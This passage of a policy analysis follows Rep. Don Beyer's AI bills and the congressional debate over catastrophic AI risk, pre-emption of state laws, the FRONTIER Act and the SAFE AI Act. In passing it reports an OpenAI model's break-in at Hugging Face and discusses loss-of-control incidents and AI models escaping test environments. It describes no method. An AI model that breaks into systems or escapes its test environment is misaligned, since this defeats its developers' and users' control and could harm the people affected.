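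The plan relies heavily on NIST, which Beyer called "the gold standard" and "the official caretaker of how long an inch is." He admitted that it had only "two-and-a-half people" assigned to the framework and said Congress would need to give it more money and staff. The framework is less exact than a unit of length, since it tells an organization which questions to ask but leaves most of the answers to the organization's judgment. The House AI Task Force later reported that the framework "is not a standards document," according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

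NIST's resources were still an issue in June 2026, when the House Science Committee considered a bill on the agency's AI center. Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the center's authorized funding to $100 million, but withdrew it.

FedScoop's interviewer suggested that critics might object that letting agencies apply the framework themselves was too weak. Beyer conceded that some agencies would do it better than others, but said, "I'd rather have 20 or 30 different efforts out there." He said some would fail and the government would learn from them. He was also content to let the Defense Department manage its own suppliers within the framework, which fits his reluctance to create a new AI agency.

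Trial and error is a poor way to deal with catastrophic risk, because the first failure could be too large to learn from, though it is reasonable for buying form-processing software, where agencies can spot and correct mistakes. Each agency would also be responsible only for its own use of a frontier model, not for the safety of the model as a whole.

The bill also exempts national security systems, which by law include those used for intelligence work, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon. The Defense Department would therefore not have to apply the framework to some of its most dangerous uses of AI. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, judged that the bill could make the government's AI safer and more secure, but it is unlikely to do much more than that.

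The 2024 version went to two committees and expired when that Congress ended. Lieu, Beyer and Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, introduced another version on May 14, 2026, and the House referred it to the Science Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, 2026). It was not among the ten bills on AI and data centers that the committee approved the following month.

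### The CREATE AI Act

The Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act has come closest to passing. Obernolte and Beyer introduced the current version, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. It would permanently establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data, software and test environments. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024.

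The bill addresses a shortage of computing power at universities. Most can't afford enough to train and study large models, so much of the research happens inside a few companies, on questions those companies choose. In Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, Beyer called the bill "wildly bipartisan" and said it would make the tools for building AI available "to every American." That slightly overstates its reach, since a summary in The Lobby News' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) describes a program for researchers, educators and students.

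Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what those people did with the computers. Independent researchers could check companies' safety claims or work on the alignment problem, which few can do now on large models. They could also use the computers to make AI more capable, and the bill's supporters mostly talk about innovation. In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, for instance, MacKenzie quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation saying that wider access "accelerates innovation." Someone who wants to slow AI down, as Beyer did in the summer of 2025, might hesitate over that, although a university project is unlikely to produce a frontier model on a shared public system.

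The Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but the full House never voted on it. Senators introduced their own version in April 2026. The House committee approved the current bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action as of early September.

### The AI Environmental Impacts Act

Beyer and Eshoo introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in the House in February 2024, alongside a Senate version from Ed Markey of Massachusetts. It would have directed the Environmental Protection Agency to study the energy, water and electronic waste involved in AI, and NIST to set up a voluntary system for companies to report their own impacts. The bill does not address catastrophic risk, but it matters locally because Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world.

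Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 34–1 for a different bill with a similar purpose. It would direct NIST to improve how data centers measure and report their energy and water use.

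## His part in Congress's response to catastrophic risk

Beyer has done more about catastrophic risk by working with other members than by leading bills. He was vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus by 2023 and its co-chair by December 2025. He has no vote on the committees that write most AI law, so he has mostly recruited allies and pressed House leaders to act.

### The nuclear launch bill

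The first AI bill Beyer backed that addressed a risk of mass death was the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which he introduced in April 2023 with Ted Lieu and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Ed Markey introduced it in the Senate. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to let an autonomous weapons system launch a nuclear weapon, or pick targets for one, without meaningful human control. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a person involved in such decisions, but the sponsors wanted a law because a later administration could drop the policy without asking Congress.

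The bill covered only the last step before a launch. A president warned of incoming missiles may have minutes to respond, and a person could still order a launch because of an AI system's false alarm. The bill also addressed a different danger from the loss of control that Beyer later came to fear, since people would have to give the machine the authority to launch. The House never voted on the bill. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress adopted only a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

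### The task force and its 14 bills

The House AI Task Force, which Jay Obernolte and Lieu led, published its final report in December 2024. The 273-page report made more than 80 recommendations, on subjects from farming to copyright. No chapter was about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The report came closest to those subjects in its discussion of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It found little evidence so far for restricting them and advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it recommended judging how much AI adds to the existing danger.

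Asking what AI adds is sensible, because a chatbot that only repeats what is in a library book doesn't make anyone more dangerous. But the advice to focus on demonstrable harms works badly for loss of control, because the first clear demonstration could be the disaster itself. Beyer had considered it part of his job to keep the group from forgetting existential risk, and the report suggests he had limited success.

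He did not seem unhappy with the result. In his 2024 embassy speech, he contrasted the "very light touch" of American policy with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on AI companies. He called the difference "pretty stark," ARLnow reported, but thought passing the group's 14 bills would be "sort of unprecedented, for Congress to be this forward-looking."

All 24 members had endorsed the 14 bills, and some got through committee, but none reached the full House. Beyer told Nextgov/FCW this was for "strange but real reasons." By May 2025 members had reintroduced all of the bills, but no committee had taken any up. Beyer said the fight over government funding and Donald Trump's tax and spending bill had crowded them out. He and others were also encouraging Speaker Mike Johnson to create a second task force.

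In early 2026, at an event that MeriTalk covered, Beyer said Congress had done little on AI since the task force, apart from the Take It Down Act, which targets sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. He guessed that about 25 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy. He asked why AI would be any different when Congress had failed to solve climate change, immigration or Social Security.

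### Who should regulate AI, Congress or the states

While Congress stalled, states passed their own laws, including California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk. The main fight over AI in Congress then became pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept them.

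Beyer responded the same day in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025). He called the order "a terrible idea" that would create a "lawless Wild West environment for AI companies." He also said that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, and that this was the order's "unstated goal." He did not explain how, but the reason is probably that AI companies might accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state laws, and they have no reason to bargain if the president gives them that relief unconditionally.

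"Lawless" was an exaggeration, because laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products still apply to AI companies. Beyer also argued that the order probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. That argument has some force against the threat to withhold money. A simpler objection is that overriding state law is a job for Congress, which had just refused to do it.

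In the spring of 2026 Beyer and four other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect. Beyer's office lists 29 more House supporters in *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, all Democrats, although he had said in December that he was talking to members of both parties. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii sponsored the Senate version. The bill would still allow Congress to override state laws later, which Beyer did not rule out. He said states "must retain the ability to implement policies to protect the American public" until federal action ensured AI was safe.

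In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its own legislative recommendations, which also called for overriding state laws. States kept passing AI laws anyway, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The best case for a single national rule came from members who also wanted to regulate AI. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act and defended it in the Bloomberg Government op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that companies need uniform rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A company sells the same model everywhere and cannot train a separate one for each state. If ten states each demanded a different audit, its safety staff could spend their time on paperwork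 without making the model any safer. The federal government also knows more than any state about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and foreign spies.

But selling one model nationwide also helps the case for state laws, because if California makes a developer fix a dangerous model, people in Ohio benefit too. The cost of complying with several laws also matters less for frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars a year. Beyer argued at the MeriTalk event that letting states try shows "what works and what doesn't work." That is a good reason to let them experiment with disclosure rules, which a legislature can easily correct, but a weaker reason to let them experiment with emergency powers over a model that could do harm nationwide, where the federal government has to be able to act.

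Beyer's position is most persuasive on timing, because a state law that goes away before a federal one replaces it leaves a gap. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, though its own safety rules would have filled part of the gap. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought the override was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

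### Voluntary testing

That same week, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models to the government for a 30-day review. His administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, and Bullock traces the shift to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

Beyer criticized the order in his office's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*. He said companies could still release powerful models without any meaningful review, and that a "largely voluntary and classified approach is simply not sufficient." He also objected that the order set out no procedure for dealing with a threat once reviewers found one, and that it could divert existing federal grants to work on AI vulnerabilities.

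His second complaint is the more serious. A careful company might well volunteer for review, and testing its model would teach the government something. But the order gave reviewers no clear way to delay a model's release, even if they found that the model could take down a power grid, so any delay would depend on the company's goodwill. A company racing a competitor would also have a strong reason to skip the review altogether.

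### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill based on their draft. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its rules are stricter for larger developers.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
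| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough |

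The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, which it could do even if the framework was weak. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate. Both would have access to the company's staff, records and systems. The rules also cover models that a company uses only internally, which Beyer's transparency bill seems to leave out.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

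The verifier would not have to find that a model met any fixed limit on this risk. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh it. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll would be

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths.

If the company could show that the model's medical research would probably save 1,000 lives, the model might pass. This is a reasonable approach to ordinary risks, but it depends on two numbers that nobody knows well, and the company has an incentive to be optimistic about both. It also gives no extra weight to harms that people could never recover from.

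The company would also choose its own verifier, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the industry and let the Commerce Department revoke the license of one that approved unsafe models. But it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

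The bill would give its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. After giving the company a chance to challenge that order, the secretary could issue a final one for 90 days and renew it as long as the danger lasted. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

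The bill came days after news of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," and under the bill they probably wouldn't. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody got hurt. It interprets this to include every escape from a test environment, but says the government could act only on large events. That is mostly right, though the 50 casualties or $1 billion need only be foreseeable. An escape that did little damage could still justify an emergency order if it showed that the same model might soon do much worse.

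A less obvious weakness is that regulators could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be as dangerous as today's frontier models. Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill would override state law more narrowly than the June draft. It would block states from setting their own catastrophic-risk requirements for developers on public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own agencies. They could perhaps also require a safety measure such as a kill switch, although courts might have to decide that. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress repealed it, and it would cover much of what SB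 53 does.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and Beyer is not among them. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor and a Democrat from a neighboring Virginia district, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass and become law that year. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and Beyer is on neither. Trahan's office called him a Science Committee member that September, but his own office says his eight years there are over.

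### The September letter

Beyer and Rep. Lori Trahan sent House leaders a letter on September 16, 2026. Its ten signers, seven Democrats and three Republicans, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said the House could immediately take up bills to strengthen oversight, security and transparency. According to Trahan's office, the signers said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. They were especially worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and the financial system.

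The letter brought together people who disagreed about pre-emption. Obernolte and Trahan had written the FRONTIER Act, while Beyer, Lieu and Sara Jacobs had introduced the GUARDRAILS Act. They could agree that the House should vote on something, which was probably the most the letter could achieve. A letter cannot force a vote, and with "dozens" of bills available, leaders could easily choose minor ones.

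The same day, Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that President Trump, by contrast, had called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said the only safeguard needed was a president with a "high IQ." Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, disagreed and asked Congress for a national framework with mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection.

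### A new caucus and a bill of his own

On November 19, 2026, Beyer helped start a second AI caucus, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he chairs with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It had 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought it notable that seven of the 26 were Republicans, given how firmly the White House opposed regulating AI. Three of the seven come from Utah, where Cox had given them some political cover.

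The older caucus is for members with any interest in AI. The new one is for those worried about its most serious risks, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides identifies in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. When something goes wrong, the caucus plans to have developers, outside experts and officials brief members quickly. It will also endorse bills and give members who, like Beyer, are not on the relevant committees a way to influence legislation. Like the older caucus, it cannot advance a bill. It has 29 members, slightly more than the 25 or so who Beyer had thought were paying attention at the start of the year.

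On the same day, Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. Outsiders would check the companies' work. The government could impose civil penalties and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies should show that "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

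Most of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act would let states pass stricter laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," according to her office. For example, a state could require incident reports within 24 hours under the SAFE AI Act but not under the FRONTIER Act. Jacobs also said that the bill would adapt as the technology changed, which would be an improvement if it let regulators lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

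Letting states go further makes the SAFE AI Act less appealing to the many companies and Republicans who want a single national standard in return for accepting federal rules. Maloy's support shows that the idea can attract some Republicans, especially those who care about states' rights. Beyer called the outline a "roadmap" and asked safety experts for comments while the sponsors worked with the relevant committees. The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and described it as the boldest and most comprehensive AI safety legislation so far.

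### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. When they take control in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Early in 2026, Beyer said that if his party won the House, he would be "doing everything I can with the new speaker and his team" to get more done on AI. Several of his allies are in a good position to help. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, joined the new caucus, as did Doris Matsui, the senior Democrat on the communications and technology subcommittee and a sponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act.

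The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, since it too expires in early January. The new majority could also refuse to override state laws without strong federal rules in return, which would give Beyer much of what he wanted from the GUARDRAILS Act even if that bill never passed. But his fellow Democrats Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California sponsored the FRONTIER Act with its limits on the states, and Beyer would have to win them over or compromise.

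Trump can still veto whatever they agree on, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In the House, that would require far more Republicans than the eight in Beyer's new caucus. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.
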